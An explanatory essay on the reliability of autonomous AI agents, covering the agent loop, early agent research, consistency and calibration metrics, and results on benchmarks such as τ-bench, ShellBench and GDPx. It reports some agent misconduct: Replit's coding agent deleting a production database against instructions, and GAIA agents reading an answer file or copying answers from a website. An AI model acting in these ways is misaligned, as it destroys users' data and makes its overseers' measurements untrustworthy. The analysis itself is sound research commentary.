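# Can learning-based methods make autonomous software agents reliable for open-ended tasks?

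## What is an autonomous software agent, and what makes a task open-ended?

An autonomous software agent is a program that pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again, without a person approving each step. Companies now use them to write and test code, search the web, fill in forms and answer customers' mail. The idea predates the language models that most agents now run on, which are large neural networks trained on text. In *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers*, a 1995 MIT News article, Pattie Maes, who directed the Autonomous Agents group at the MIT Media Lab, defined a software agent as a process that inhabits "the world of computers and networks" and can carry out a set of tasks there on its own. Unlike a chatbot built on the same model, which stops after giving its answer, an agent uses the result of each action to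 choose the next.

### The agent loop, on a month of expenses

An office worker has a company card, a mailbox full of receipts and a spreadsheet that the finance department wants by the fifth of the month. She gives an agent the goal in one sentence: match every September charge to its receipt, fill in the spreadsheet and list whatever is missing.

The agent first needs the card statement. The model can only produce text, so it writes a request that names a tool (a file reader) and an input (the statement). The request goes to the harness, the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, files, memory and permissions. The harness checks that the request is allowed, opens the file and adds the contents to the text that the model receives next. The added text, called the observation, shows 31 charges, the first of them €212.40 to a hotel in Lyon.

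The model now requests a mailbox search for the hotel's name. The harness runs the search and returns two messages, a booking confirmation for €190 and an invoice for €212.40. The model picks the invoice, which includes the breakfasts and the city tax, and requests a new row in the spreadsheet. The harness writes the row and confirms the change. The same cycle of observation, action and result repeats for the other thirty charges. A run is one complete attempt, from the employee's sentence to the finished spreadsheet.

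OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this loop in Codex, the company's programming agent, and calls it the core of every AI agent. The Codex harness also has to manage which text the model sees, because a model can take in only so much at once. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), OpenAI learned some of its methods from bugs that users reported.

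*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the arrangement in a formula, agent = language model + harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) splits the harness further into six parts, and each has an obvious job in the expenses example:

- The observation interface turns a PDF statement into text.
- The context manager selects which of the forty emails found so far the model still sees.
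- The control loop calls the model again after each result.
- The action interface offers the mailbox search and the spreadsheet.
- The state store keeps the half-filled spreadsheet if the computer restarts.
- The verification and governance layer checks the rows against the statement's total and blocks any attempt to make a payment.

"Harness" has no settled definition, as *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out, and some writers prefer "scaffold" for all or part of it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, illustrates the boundary between harness and model. Its documentation, cited in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

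A success rate measures the model and harness together. If the mailbox search returns only the first twenty messages and the taxi receipt is in the twenty-first, the agent will report a missing receipt, and a better model may not fix the problem. Changing the model can also change the results, so we should not expect the Codex harness to perform the same with every model it can run.

### Closed tasks and open-ended ones

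Sorting mail into fixed folders is a closed task. The owner has already named the folders, each message arrives complete, she can easily tell which folder is right, and she can fix a wrong choice in seconds. Programs did this fairly well by 2001, when Middleton's review *Interface agents* described a mail filter, Re:Agent, that sorted messages into "work" or "other". It was about 95% accurate with a neural network and 97% when it compared each message with its nearest past examples. Middleton attributed the high accuracy to the simplicity of the task. MailCat, which had to pick among a user's folders, was right 60–80% of the time with one guess and 80–98% with three. The comparison is loose because the two programs handled different people's mail, but one would expect lower first-guess accuracy on the harder task.

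A task is open-ended if nobody can fully specify its steps, situations and standard of success beforehand. The expenses job is open-ended, even though it looks like routine clerical work. For example, a hotel might refund one night three weeks after the stay, a colleague might have paid for a shared taxi and kept the receipt, or an airline might send an invoice link that has expired. A programmer could write a rule for each of these cases, but new ones would come up the next month.

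Requests often leave out information the agent needs. Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, worked through the request "Send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU" (Carnegie Mellon University), which a human assistant would handle easily. Their softbot, a program that planned sequences of Unix commands and internet services, had to determine which Mitchell and which memos were meant, whether to use email or fax, and what to do if the memos were confidential or Mitchell was out of town. It could not assume that the one Mitchell in its records was the only one, so it ran a directory command to find everyone of that name at the university and asked the user to choose only if there were several. If the search looked likely to take long, as for a Mitchell with no employer given, it asked the user first. An expenses agent that cannot find a receipt must likewise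 choose between searching further and interrupting the person who wanted to hand off the work.

It can also be hard to tell whether the job has been done properly. The spreadsheet's total can equal the statement's total while half the rows have the wrong category, or while an unexplained €40 is filed under "miscellaneous". A precise goal does not solve this problem. Etzioni and Weld gave the example "Reduce disk utilization below 90%", which a program can achieve by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody has backed up. Planning algorithms of the kind they used come with a proof that any plan they output will reach the stated goal, given certain assumptions, but the proof does not rule out deleting the files, because that also reaches the goal.

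The deleted files also show the last difficulty, that actions have lasting effects. Moving a message to the wrong folder is easy to undo, but it is harder to undo a false claim or an angry email to a hotel about an invoice that was already in the mailbox. Etzioni and Weld wanted a softbot to refuse destructive changes, put back whatever it had disturbed and use valuable resources sparingly. They acknowledged that these ideas were preliminary and not yet implemented.

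Open-endedness is a matter of degree, and a designer can change it. Sorting mail becomes open-ended when a message fits no folder. An employer can make the expenses job less open-ended by requiring everyone to book through one travel site, and ordinary code can convert currencies without a model. Anthropic made a corresponding distinction for software in a December 2024 post by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang. In what they call a workflow, language models and tools follow a path that a programmer fixed in code. In an agent, the model directs its own steps and its own use of tools. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the distinction in *Building effective agents*, having complained that most people who say "agent" assume that everyone shares their definition. For expenses, a workflow would search for each merchant's name, compare amounts and write either a row or the word "missing". It would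 handle most months' charges but fail on the shared taxi. The reason to use an agent is to handle the charges that the fixed path cannot, but those are also the charges on which an agent is most likely to go wrong.

### Where learning comes in

The agent's policy, the learned rule that maps what it has seen so far to its next action, is a language model, which is a neural network. The agent's preference for an invoice over a booking confirmation came from training, not from a written instruction. The model was trained first on text, then usually on examples of good behaviour and through trial and reward.

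A learned classifier is a model trained to sort inputs, actions or results into categories such as safe and unsafe. In the expenses agent, one classifier might screen incoming mail for planted instructions ("forward this mailbox to the address below"). Another might check each action the model proposes before the harness carries it out, and a verifier might estimate whether a finished row matches its receipt. A classifier only returns a verdict, so someone still has to decide whether the harness tries again, stops or asks the employee when the verdict is bad.

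Evolutionary search changes the agent's design between runs. Suppose a firm writes twenty versions of the agent's instructions and tries each on last year's expenses, for which it already has the correct answers. It keeps the versions that score best, varies them and repeats the process for many rounds. The instructions, the tools or the harness's code can improve while the model inside stays the same. Learning classifier systems, an older technique that evolves sets of if-then rules, are mainly a form of evolutionary search despite their name. The fitness function, which is the score that decides which versions survive, is also hard to get right when it is unclear what counts as success. If it checks only that the totals agree, the search will favour versions that quickly file expenses under "miscellaneous" instead of finding the right category.

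### From hand-written rules to language models

In *Learning Interface Agents*, Maes and Kozierok (1993) criticized the two approaches then available for building assistant programs. The first left the programming to the user. In Oval, for example, people wrote their own rules for sorting mail, so they had to notice when a rule would help, express it in an abstract language and rewrite it whenever their habits changed. The second approach relied on specialists. UCEgo, an assistant for Unix users, contained a large body of hand-entered knowledge about Unix. Builders could reuse little of this knowledge for other applications, and it could not adapt to individual users. Etzioni and Weld's softbot took a similar but more flexible approach. It could combine services in orders that no programmer had written down, but a programmer still had to describe each service in logic.

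Maes and Kozierok had the program learn by watching the user instead. Their mail and calendar agents stored each situation, described by features such as the sender and the keywords in the subject line, together with what the user did. When a new message or invitation arrived, the agent compared it with the stored cases, giving more weight to features that had predicted the user's actions well. It then picked the highest-scoring action among the few closest cases, for instance five. They say this works only if users' behaviour is repetitive and differs a good deal from one user to the next. The first condition excludes much of what makes a task open-ended, because the agent would have no similar stored cases for something like a hotel refund that comes up once in three years.

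Other learning agents of the period had mixed results at best. Middleton's review includes CAP, a calendar manager whose predictions were right 47% of the time on average, which was "not sufficient for automation". It also includes Open Sesame!, which watched for repetitive tasks and offered to take them over, but users followed only 2 of its 129 suggestions.

Language models removed several of these limits. The softbot's users filled in request forms, which the program translated into logic, while an agent built on a language model accepts an ordinary sentence. It can also attempt a task unlike any the user has done before, because its training text contained plenty about hotels, refunds and taxes. According to Maes, the useful agents of 1995 had one area of expertise each, whereas one model can now be used in many harnesses. But language-model agents lost the ability of Maes and Kozierok's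 agents to point to the particular past cases behind a suggestion. Maes had expected people to come to trust agents largely through that ability.

### Maes on competence and trust

Maes's "Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload", published in *Communications of the ACM* in July 1994, addresses two questions, according to *Agents*, a set of Brandeis University lecture notes on the paper. The first is competence, or how an agent acquires the knowledge to decide when to help, what to help with and how. The second is trust, or how to make sure the user feels comfortable delegating to the agent. The older approaches did badly on both. Rules that users write are only as trustworthy as the users' programming, and a system built on an expert's knowledge comes from somebody else, so the user may not know its limits.

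Maes proposed that an agent become competent by learning from four sources: watching the user, feedback, explicit instruction and advice from other people's agents. To build trust, she proposed that it start with few abilities and gain more gradually, giving the user time to understand how it makes decisions. Maes and Kozierok thought it a mistake to give someone a highly capable and autonomous agent on the first day, because the user would feel out of control. "Trust has to be earned, and that always takes time," Maes told *Wired* in 1995, in an interview preserved in a database of predictions at Elon University.

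The 1993 paper turned this into a mechanism. With every prediction the agent computed a confidence level, in essence

confidence = (1 − (d_same / n_same) / (d_other / n_other)) × (n_near / N)

Here d_same is the distance to the closest past case in which the user took the predicted action, and n_same is the number of close cases like it. d_other and n_other are the same quantities for cases in which the user did something else. N is the number of cases the agent consults, and n_near is how many of them lie within a set distance. Suppose a meeting invitation resembles five past ones, of which the user accepted four. The nearest acceptance is at distance 0.2 and the one refusal is at 0.6. The first factor is 1 − 0.05/0.6, or about 0.92, the second is 5/5, and the confidence is 0.92. A new agent with only two close cases in memory, both acceptances, gets 1 × 2/5 = 0.4, which is lower only because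 it has fewer close cases.

The user then set two thresholds. Above the "tell-me" threshold, the agent offered a suggestion. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acted without asking and added the action to a report she could read whenever she liked. She could set the thresholds separately for each kind of action, with a higher "do-it" threshold for actions harder to reverse.

The scheme protects the user only if wrong predictions come with low confidence. In the paper's test, seven calendar agents worked through several months' worth of meeting problems. By the end, they assigned high confidence to most of their correct predictions and low confidence to almost all of their incorrect ones. But the users were simulated, and Maes and Kozierok expected the agents to learn more slowly from real people, who are less consistent. Maes also posed the question in terms of the user's comfort, but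 people can be comfortable with an agent they should not trust.

### Once, every time, and unattended

People who argue about whether agents "work" are often answering different questions. Whether an agent can do a task at all is the easiest to settle, because one correct spreadsheet proves it. Testing whether it does the task every time requires repeated runs over months with different charges. An agent with a 90% chance of getting each month right, independently of the others, has about a 28% chance of getting through a year without an error.

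Whether an agent is safe to leave unattended depends on how it fails. Suppose one agent fails one month in five by leaving some rows blank and listing them, and another fails one month in fifty by submitting a claim with an invented receipt. The second is far more consistent, but a sensible finance department would rather leave the first unattended. Reliability in the full sense means consistent success under varied conditions, and failures that people can foresee and that do limited harm.

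"We never will get 100 percent accuracy," Maes said in the *Wired* interview, which is also in the database at Elon University. She advised people to do a task themselves if a mistake would cause serious harm, and otherwise to give an agent less autonomy the more harm its mistakes could do. Her own newsreader agent could pick a dull article or miss a good one, but she lost little when it did. An expenses agent that may only read mail and draft a spreadsheet carries a similarly low risk. Once it also has permission to submit the claim, the same error rate is much harder to accept.

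## How consistently do agents succeed when the same task is repeated or varied?

Most tests of agents report pass@1, the share of single runs that succeed. Two related scores require several runs of the same task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed. Pass@k matters to a programmer who can try an agent five times and keep the version that works, but pass^k matters more to a finance department that receives a spreadsheet from the agent every month.

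Agents with the same pass@1 can differ widely on pass@3 (at least one success in three runs) and pass^3 (success in all three). Suppose a firm tests two expenses agents on ten employees' accounts, and both get 60% of runs right. Agent A always succeeds on the same six accounts and always fails on the other four, so its pass@3 and pass^3 are both 60%. Agent B has a 60% chance on every account, independently each time, so its pass@3 is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, and its pass^3 is 0.6³, or about 22%. Most employers would prefer A because, once they knew which four accounts it gets wrong, they could give those to a person, whereas B could fail on any account.

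Shunyu Yao and colleagues used pass^k in τ-bench, their 2024 test of customer-service agents. In each task, the agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a written company policy and changes records in a database, for example to cancel a flight. Even an agent with a high average success rate is a problem for an airline if it refunds one customer and refuses another in identical circumstances.

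### Four measures of reliability

Repeating a task is only one way to test an agent. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, compared how industries such as aviation and nuclear power judge whether a system is reliable, and found four recurring concerns:

- Consistency is how similar an agent's behaviour is when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
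- Robustness is how well it copes with a reworded request, a changed data format or a failing tool.
- Predictability is how well its stated confidence indicates whether it has succeeded.
- Safety, which they define narrowly, is how often it breaks rules and how much harm results. They leave out deliberate attacks such as prompt injection.

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition does not yet fit agents, because open-ended tasks have no fixed set of conditions and no agreed standard of failure. They offer their measures as a working substitute.

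To measure consistency, they run each task several times and note p, the share of runs that succeeded. The task's outcome consistency is

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

and they average this over all tasks. If an agent succeeds in all five runs, p is 1 and the score is 1. With four successes in five the score falls to 0.36, and with three to 0.04. Five failures in five also score 1, because the agent has at least behaved the same way each time. Separate measures track how much the agent's actions, costs and running time vary between runs. A user may want some of this variation. A brainstorming agent that produced the same ideas every time would be consistent and not much use.

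An earlier version of the formula gave every task with mixed results a score of 0, so four successes in five counted the same as three. Four readers independently pointed out the mistake, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the study's results. The corrected score is still rough with so few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2 over five runs, although its true consistency is 0.

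The researchers measure robustness by dividing an agent's success rate under changed conditions by its success rate under the original ones. If an agent gets 80% of tasks right with the original instructions and 68% with reworded ones, its robustness to rewording is 68/80, or 0.85. They cap the ratio at 1 and calculate it separately for rewordings, tool failures and changed formats.

For predictability, they ask the agent after each task how confident it is, from 0 to 100. To find the calibration error, they sort the tasks into groups by stated confidence and take the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each group. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

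calibration error = sum over groups of (share of tasks in the group) × |success rate − average confidence|

Suppose an agent is 90% confident about ten spreadsheets and gets six right, and is 50% confident about ten more and gets five right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.3 and 0, so the calibration error, which is their average, is 0.15.

An agent can have no calibration error at all and still give the user little help. Take one that gets seven spreadsheets in ten right and always states 70% confidence. The employee learns nothing about which three to check. A second agent also gets seven right, but it states 95% for those and 30% for the three wrong ones. Its calibration error is higher, at 0.125, yet she would much rather have it. The ability to separate successes from failures in this way is called discrimination, and the Brier score reflects both discrimination and calibration:

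Brier score = average of (c − y)²

Here c is the stated confidence, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The first agent scores 0.21 and the second 0.03, where lower is better. Rabanser and colleagues subtract both the calibration error and the Brier score from 1, so higher is better on all their measures.

Their safety score is 1 minus the violation rate times the average severity of violations, with low severity counting as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. An agent with a high-severity violation in 2% of runs therefore scores 0.98, the same as one with a low-severity violation in 8% of runs. Because averages hide rare disasters, the researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which averages the other three. *BARC-Bench* (2026) applies a stricter standard to ordinary requests that could have harmful results. Its main measure is safety pass^5, the share of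 tasks in which none of five attempts contains a violation. An agent that stops to ask the user before doing anything unsafe still passes.

### Two years of models on two tests

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. The first was 165 questions from GAIA, which an agent answers by browsing the web, reading files and running code. The second was 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. They excluded the other 24 because other researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys.

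The agents ran every task five times, with one harness for each test. Where a model allowed it, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in its choice of words, so any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences on busy servers. To vary the conditions, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reword each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations ("latest census pls"). In other runs, they renamed data fields and changed date formats, or gave each tool call a 20% chance of an error such as a timeout.

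Accuracy rose steeply over the two years, while overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, the more open-ended test. Princeton University also reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, two of the newest models tested, were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

Progress was uneven across the four dimensions, and consistency improved little. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Agents mostly chose the same kinds of action on each run but took them in a different order.

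Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Anthropic's Claude models, although all agents remained overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Even on τ-bench, most models' stated confidence was no better than chance at identifying which results to trust, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

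The newest models also broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which matters in customer service.

Most agents coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but rewording lowered some models' scores considerably, particularly on GAIA. The researchers argue that a slight misreading does limited damage on τ-bench because there are only a few valid actions, while on GAIA it can lead the agent to run a different web search, and later steps then build on the mistake. A few typos may also have done more harm than a broken tool because the tool failures were mild. In the researchers' outline of the code, a failed call gets up to three automatic retries, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, which would leave about 2% of all calls failing permanently.

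Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two tests with one harness each are a narrow basis for conclusions about agents in general. GPT-4o judged the rule violations and could be wrong about them. Turning off the randomness may also have made the agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. Almost every agent scored better on predictability on the 26 sound τ-bench tasks than on the full 50, because agents look overconfident when their correct answers are marked wrong.

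The researchers also had to repair the GAIA harness before the final version of the study. Agents had been able to open a file that contained the correct answers, and in many cases they went straight to a website with a copy of them. A missing software component had also made them fail every task that involved an Excel file. Such errors can easily change a success rate without any change in the agent's abilities.

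The researchers also argue that their measures could have given early warning of several public failures, including one in which Replit's coding agent deleted a production database against instructions. This is plausible but unconfirmed, because they did not run the tests on those products.

### ShellBench: everyday tasks, three times each

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant for a group or checking freight charges. The researchers grouped more than 10 million real requests to AI assistants and based the tasks on the most common kinds. The agent receives a short request and a workspace that typically holds almost 200 files, including some that are outdated or irrelevant and a few phishing emails. The researchers ran 12 models in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at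 each task in every setup. One model did not run in one harness, which left 53,100 runs.

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, came first, passing 62.5% of single runs. It passed 75.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts and 48.8% all three times.

If every task had the same 62.5% chance of success and the runs were independent, the agent would pass about 95% of tasks at least once (1 − 0.375³) and about 24% all three times (0.625³). The actual figures are much closer together, and the agent failed all three attempts at about 25% of tasks, compared with the 5% that uniform chance would predict. The runs may still be independent of one another, but the chance of success must differ a great deal from task to task, with many failures concentrated in particular tasks.

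The same three figures imply that about 15% of tasks ended with two successes in three runs and about 12% with one. Another run at the same task would therefore succeed about 86% of the time after a success, but only about 23% of the time after a failure. This makes GPT-6 Astra closer to agent A in the opening example than to agent B. These figures are averages over five harnesses and three effort levels, so a task may be hard in some set-ups and easy in others.

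Other models show the same pattern. The last column below gives the cube of the single-run rate, which is what uniform chance would produce.

| Model | Single runs passed | Tasks passed all three times | All three times, by uniform chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.5% | 48.8% | 24.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 61.9% | 47.0% | 23.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 58.7% | 44.8% | 20.2% |
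| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 47.4% | 26.0% | 10.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 47.0% | 29.4% | 10.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 18.8% | 8.5% | 0.7% |

The choice of harness made little difference on average but could matter for a particular model. GPT-6 Astra, for example, passed 65.3% of runs in a harness called Pi and 55.4% in Claude Code.

A run passes ShellBench only if it meets every criterion. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 runs chose the right venue but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because the answer did not name the files that settled the budget and timing, which the user had asked it to do. That omission matters little when choosing a restaurant, but it might matter in a similar accounting task. Without the criteria on naming sources and avoiding outdated information, GPT-6 Astra's pass rate rises from 62.5% to 74.7%.

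Of the 26,151 runs that met every correctness criterion, 2,589 (9.9%) still failed a safety criterion. For GPT-6 Astra, the share was 6.5%. One task, for example, let the agent use a private calendar entry to choose a clinic appointment but required it to keep the entry out of its reply. Some of the other safety criteria had less to do with safety. Among the tasks that the researchers chose for public release, the safety criterion that agents failed most often required a plan for a child's school pickup. An answer that never mentioned the pickup failed this criterion, although such an omission is closer to incomplete work than to a harmful act.

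The results also depend heavily on grading by a model. GPT-6.1 Sol, which was also one of the 12 systems tested, graded 90 of the 100 tasks. When people checked a sample of its verdicts on single criteria, they agreed with 89.9% of them, confirming 186 of 198 passes but only 64 of 80 fails. Since one mistaken fail makes a whole run fail, the true pass rates could be somewhat higher than the published ones, but the researchers did not have people grade whole runs.

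The grading model was also sometimes inconsistent. In a separate check, it gave both a pass and a fail to 6 of 40 unchanged pieces of work when it graded them repeatedly. Koc (2026) acknowledges in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* that some of the variation between runs may come from the grader. If so, the agents are a little more consistent than they appear. Koc works for the OpenClaw Foundation, whose harness was one of the five tested, so an independent replication would be useful.

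### Humanity's First Exam: simple questions, every time

Models can be inconsistent even on easy problems. *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google DeepMind test (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four closely related ones. The top five models got 96–98% of single attempts right, and they scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough. When every attempt at all four related questions had to succeed, they averaged 85.8%, and one of the weaker models scored 18.6% by the same measure.

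In this test, models give single answers without tools or a harness, so it measures the model inside an agent rather than the agent itself. The questions are also not a fair sample of easy ones, because the researchers started from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and favoured failures that would look absurd to people. The results therefore don't show that the best models fail one simple task in seven.

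The result shows that a model can score about 97% on single attempts at questions it can answer and still be noticeably unreliable when those questions are repeated or slightly varied. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. An expenses agent that reads photographed receipts relies on visual perception dozens of times in one run.

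### Does reliability lag behind capability?

In *New Paper*, their announcement of the Princeton study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan describe the aim as "quantifying the capability-reliability gap". One objection is that reliability needs no separate study, because sufficiently capable agents will also be reliable. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can correctly state 100% confidence every time.

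Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only when accuracy is perfect. Agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep designing harder tests as agents master the old ones. When accuracy is imperfect, two equally accurate agents can differ in ways that matter to a user. One may fail on the same tasks every time, so people can identify those tasks and guard against the failures, while the other fails on different tasks each time.

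On ShellBench, Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder Full had nearly the same single-run pass rate (pass@1) in the OpenClaw harness, at 49.3% and 48.7%. But Claude Opus 5.5 passed 32.3% of tasks in all three runs and Muse Wonder Full passed only 24.3%, so comparing them on pass@1 alone would miss this difference in consistency.

Still, I think the objection is stronger than the reply suggests, because capability brings some consistency well before an agent succeeds every time. An agent with an average success rate of 80% must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.36, and one with a rate of 95% must have at least 0.81. The best ShellBench models also repeat their successes more often. GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 is 78% of its pass@1, compared with 63% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 45% for GPT-6 Luna.

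The size of the lag is also hard to interpret, because accuracy and the overall reliability score are different kinds of scale. On Princeton University's leaderboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The least accurate agent scored 0.92 for robustness, because its low success rate fell only a little when conditions changed. It scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, largely because it repeatedly failed the same tasks. Since even a poor agent can score this high, the reliability score has little room to rise as agents improve.

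So reliability is improving in the sense that matters most to someone who wants the job done. If accuracy rises and consistency does not fall, agents will succeed repeatedly on more tasks. The Princeton results also show gains in calibration and rule-following. It is less clear how far the trend continues in the newest models, because the Princeton series ends with models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and ShellBench tested later ones on different tasks and at a single point in time. ShellBench's tasks were also short, with a median run of one to three minutes depending on the harness, and success generally falls as tasks get longer.

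Whether the improvement is enough depends on who checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that people may find an agent helpful as an assistant if it gets nine tasks in ten right, yet be unable to accept it as an autonomous system if they cannot predict which tasks it will fail. Any gain in accuracy helps an employee who reviews every spreadsheet, but a department that wants to stop reviewing them needs the agent to flag its own bad ones. The newest models made no clear progress on this ability, called discrimination, on GAIA.

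## How well do agents do real jobs without supervision?

Most ShellBench runs took only a few minutes. Professional assignments can take a person hours or days, and researchers have recently built several tests from assignments that long. The best agents finished about a quarter of the assignments on one test and less than a twentieth on another. Yet agents have completed very large programming projects in days. Much of the difference comes from how easily the agent or anyone else can tell whether the work is right.

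### Finished work and partial credit

Suppose an agent prepares five expense spreadsheets, and a grader gives them 100%, 90%, 90%, 80% and 40%. The average is 80%, but only one spreadsheet is finished. *RSIAgent* (2026), a study of agents that improve by exploring unfamiliar software, gives formulas for both ways of scoring:

partial score = 100 × (sum of all task scores) / N

full-completion score = 100 × (number of tasks with a score of exactly 1) / N

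Each task's score runs from 0 to 1, and N is the number of tasks. An employee who plans to correct the spreadsheets herself may care about the first number, but the second matters more if nobody will look at them.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, based on projects that more than 250 professionals had already completed, often over days or weeks. Engineers tried out each task, and a committee of experts reviewed it. The researchers published only about a tenth of the tasks so that developers cannot train their models on the rest.

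A program usually grades the work by comparing the agent's files with the expert's. Under the most common rule, the work earns points for quality only if it first meets a basic condition. In a manufacturing task, for example, instructions that would make the cutting tool collide with something score 0, however accurate the rest of the part would be.

The best result came from OpenAI's Codex harness with the model GPT-5.5. It finished 24.0% of the public tasks overall, and its results varied greatly across three overlapping groups of tasks:

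| Group of tasks | Number of tasks | Fully completed | Average score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term (within partial reach of current agents) | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum (at least one from every field) | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam (the hardest) | 38 | 0.0% | 11.2% |

The agent finished fewer than two in five jobs, though a reader might expect two in three from the 64.7% alone. On the hardest group, no agent completed more than one of the 38 tasks (2.6%).

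Lack of time explains few of these failures, since only 3.8% of runs hit the five-hour limit. The same combination of Codex and GPT-5.5 scores 82% on Terminal-Bench, a popular test of command-line work, but it finished only 23.3% of the 105 Agents' Last Exam tasks that agents can also attempt through typed commands. A high score on short technical tasks is therefore a poor guide to performance on longer professional ones.

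These results date from June 2026. OpenAI has since published GPT-6.2 Astra's scores on the test, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, so 24.0% may no longer be the record.

### Freelance projects, office software and company deals

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on about 250 projects that clients paid freelancers to do. Human experts judge whether the agent's work meets a professional standard. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety launched the test in late 2025, and by mid-2026 the figure was still below 5%, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*. This is the lowest score of the group, but the test's standard is probably the closest to what a paying client would accept.

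*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) focuses on whole workflows in desktop programs, such as editing documents or using engineering software. It has 108 tasks, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026). The grader checks the state of the computer at the end of the run. As with Agents' Last Exam, researchers can count either finished tasks or partial progress.

Scores on OSWorld 2.0 are hard to compare because test conditions differ. *RSIAgent* covers only the 82 tasks that work offline, and counts one of them as a failure because its setup broke, which lowers its score by 1.2 percentage points. Most of the official results come from agents that can only click and type on the screen, while *LongHorizon-Harness* also lets its agent run typed commands. Some tasks require the agent to ask the user for information or permission. A language model plays the user,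 and a real user might answer less clearly or not at all. In the *LongHorizon-Harness* experiments, the agent, the simulated user and the evaluator all ran on the same model.

The newest of these tests is GDPx, from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose the fields in which they expect advanced AI to earn the most money, including chip design, law and finance, and left out others, such as government and insurance. The *GDPx* website lists 206 tasks from 14 specialist companies, across 11 fields.

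Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes a finance task in which a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million. The agent has to find the relevant facts among some 2,000 files, much as a junior associate would. The default time limit is eight hours.

The GDPx score averages three attempts at each task and weights every field equally. According to MeNow's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT*, some fields give partial credit and others do not, so the score isn't a pure completion rate. Law and finance give no partial credit by default, and nearly every model scored zero in both at launch.

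Claude Opus 5.5 had the best overall score, 12.0%, when GDPx launched in early November 2026. By 26 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's score was about double the 9.6% of the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

### How much do the low scores mean?

These percentages don't measure the share of all office work that agents can do. Test designers often look for tasks that current models fail, because a test that every model passes cannot rank them. Kan and colleagues, for example, discuss the expertise needed to write tasks that the leading models solve less than 20% of the time. A random sample of office work would include many easier tasks.

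Refusals also lower some GDPx scores. Several models have safety classifiers that block certain requests in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (research on making AI systems do what people intend), so Kan and colleagues publish a second ranking without these three fields. An employer who needs a security audit may not care why the agent failed to deliver one, but a refusal is little evidence of whether the model could have done the work.

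Low scores can also go out of date quickly. *APEX-Agents* (2026) contains 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. In January, the best model passed 24.0% of them in single runs. On Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark*, a separate implementation of the test, Qwen4 Max leads with 59.1%. Differences between the two implementations may explain some of the gap, but newer models probably account for much of it.

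The tests may also be too easy. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed APEX-Agents, the Remote Labor Index and OpenAI's GDPval. They expect agents to become more useful in practice as scores on these tests rise. But the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not show that an agent could take over a whole profession. In a real job, someone first has to notice that a task needs doing and find out what the client wants.

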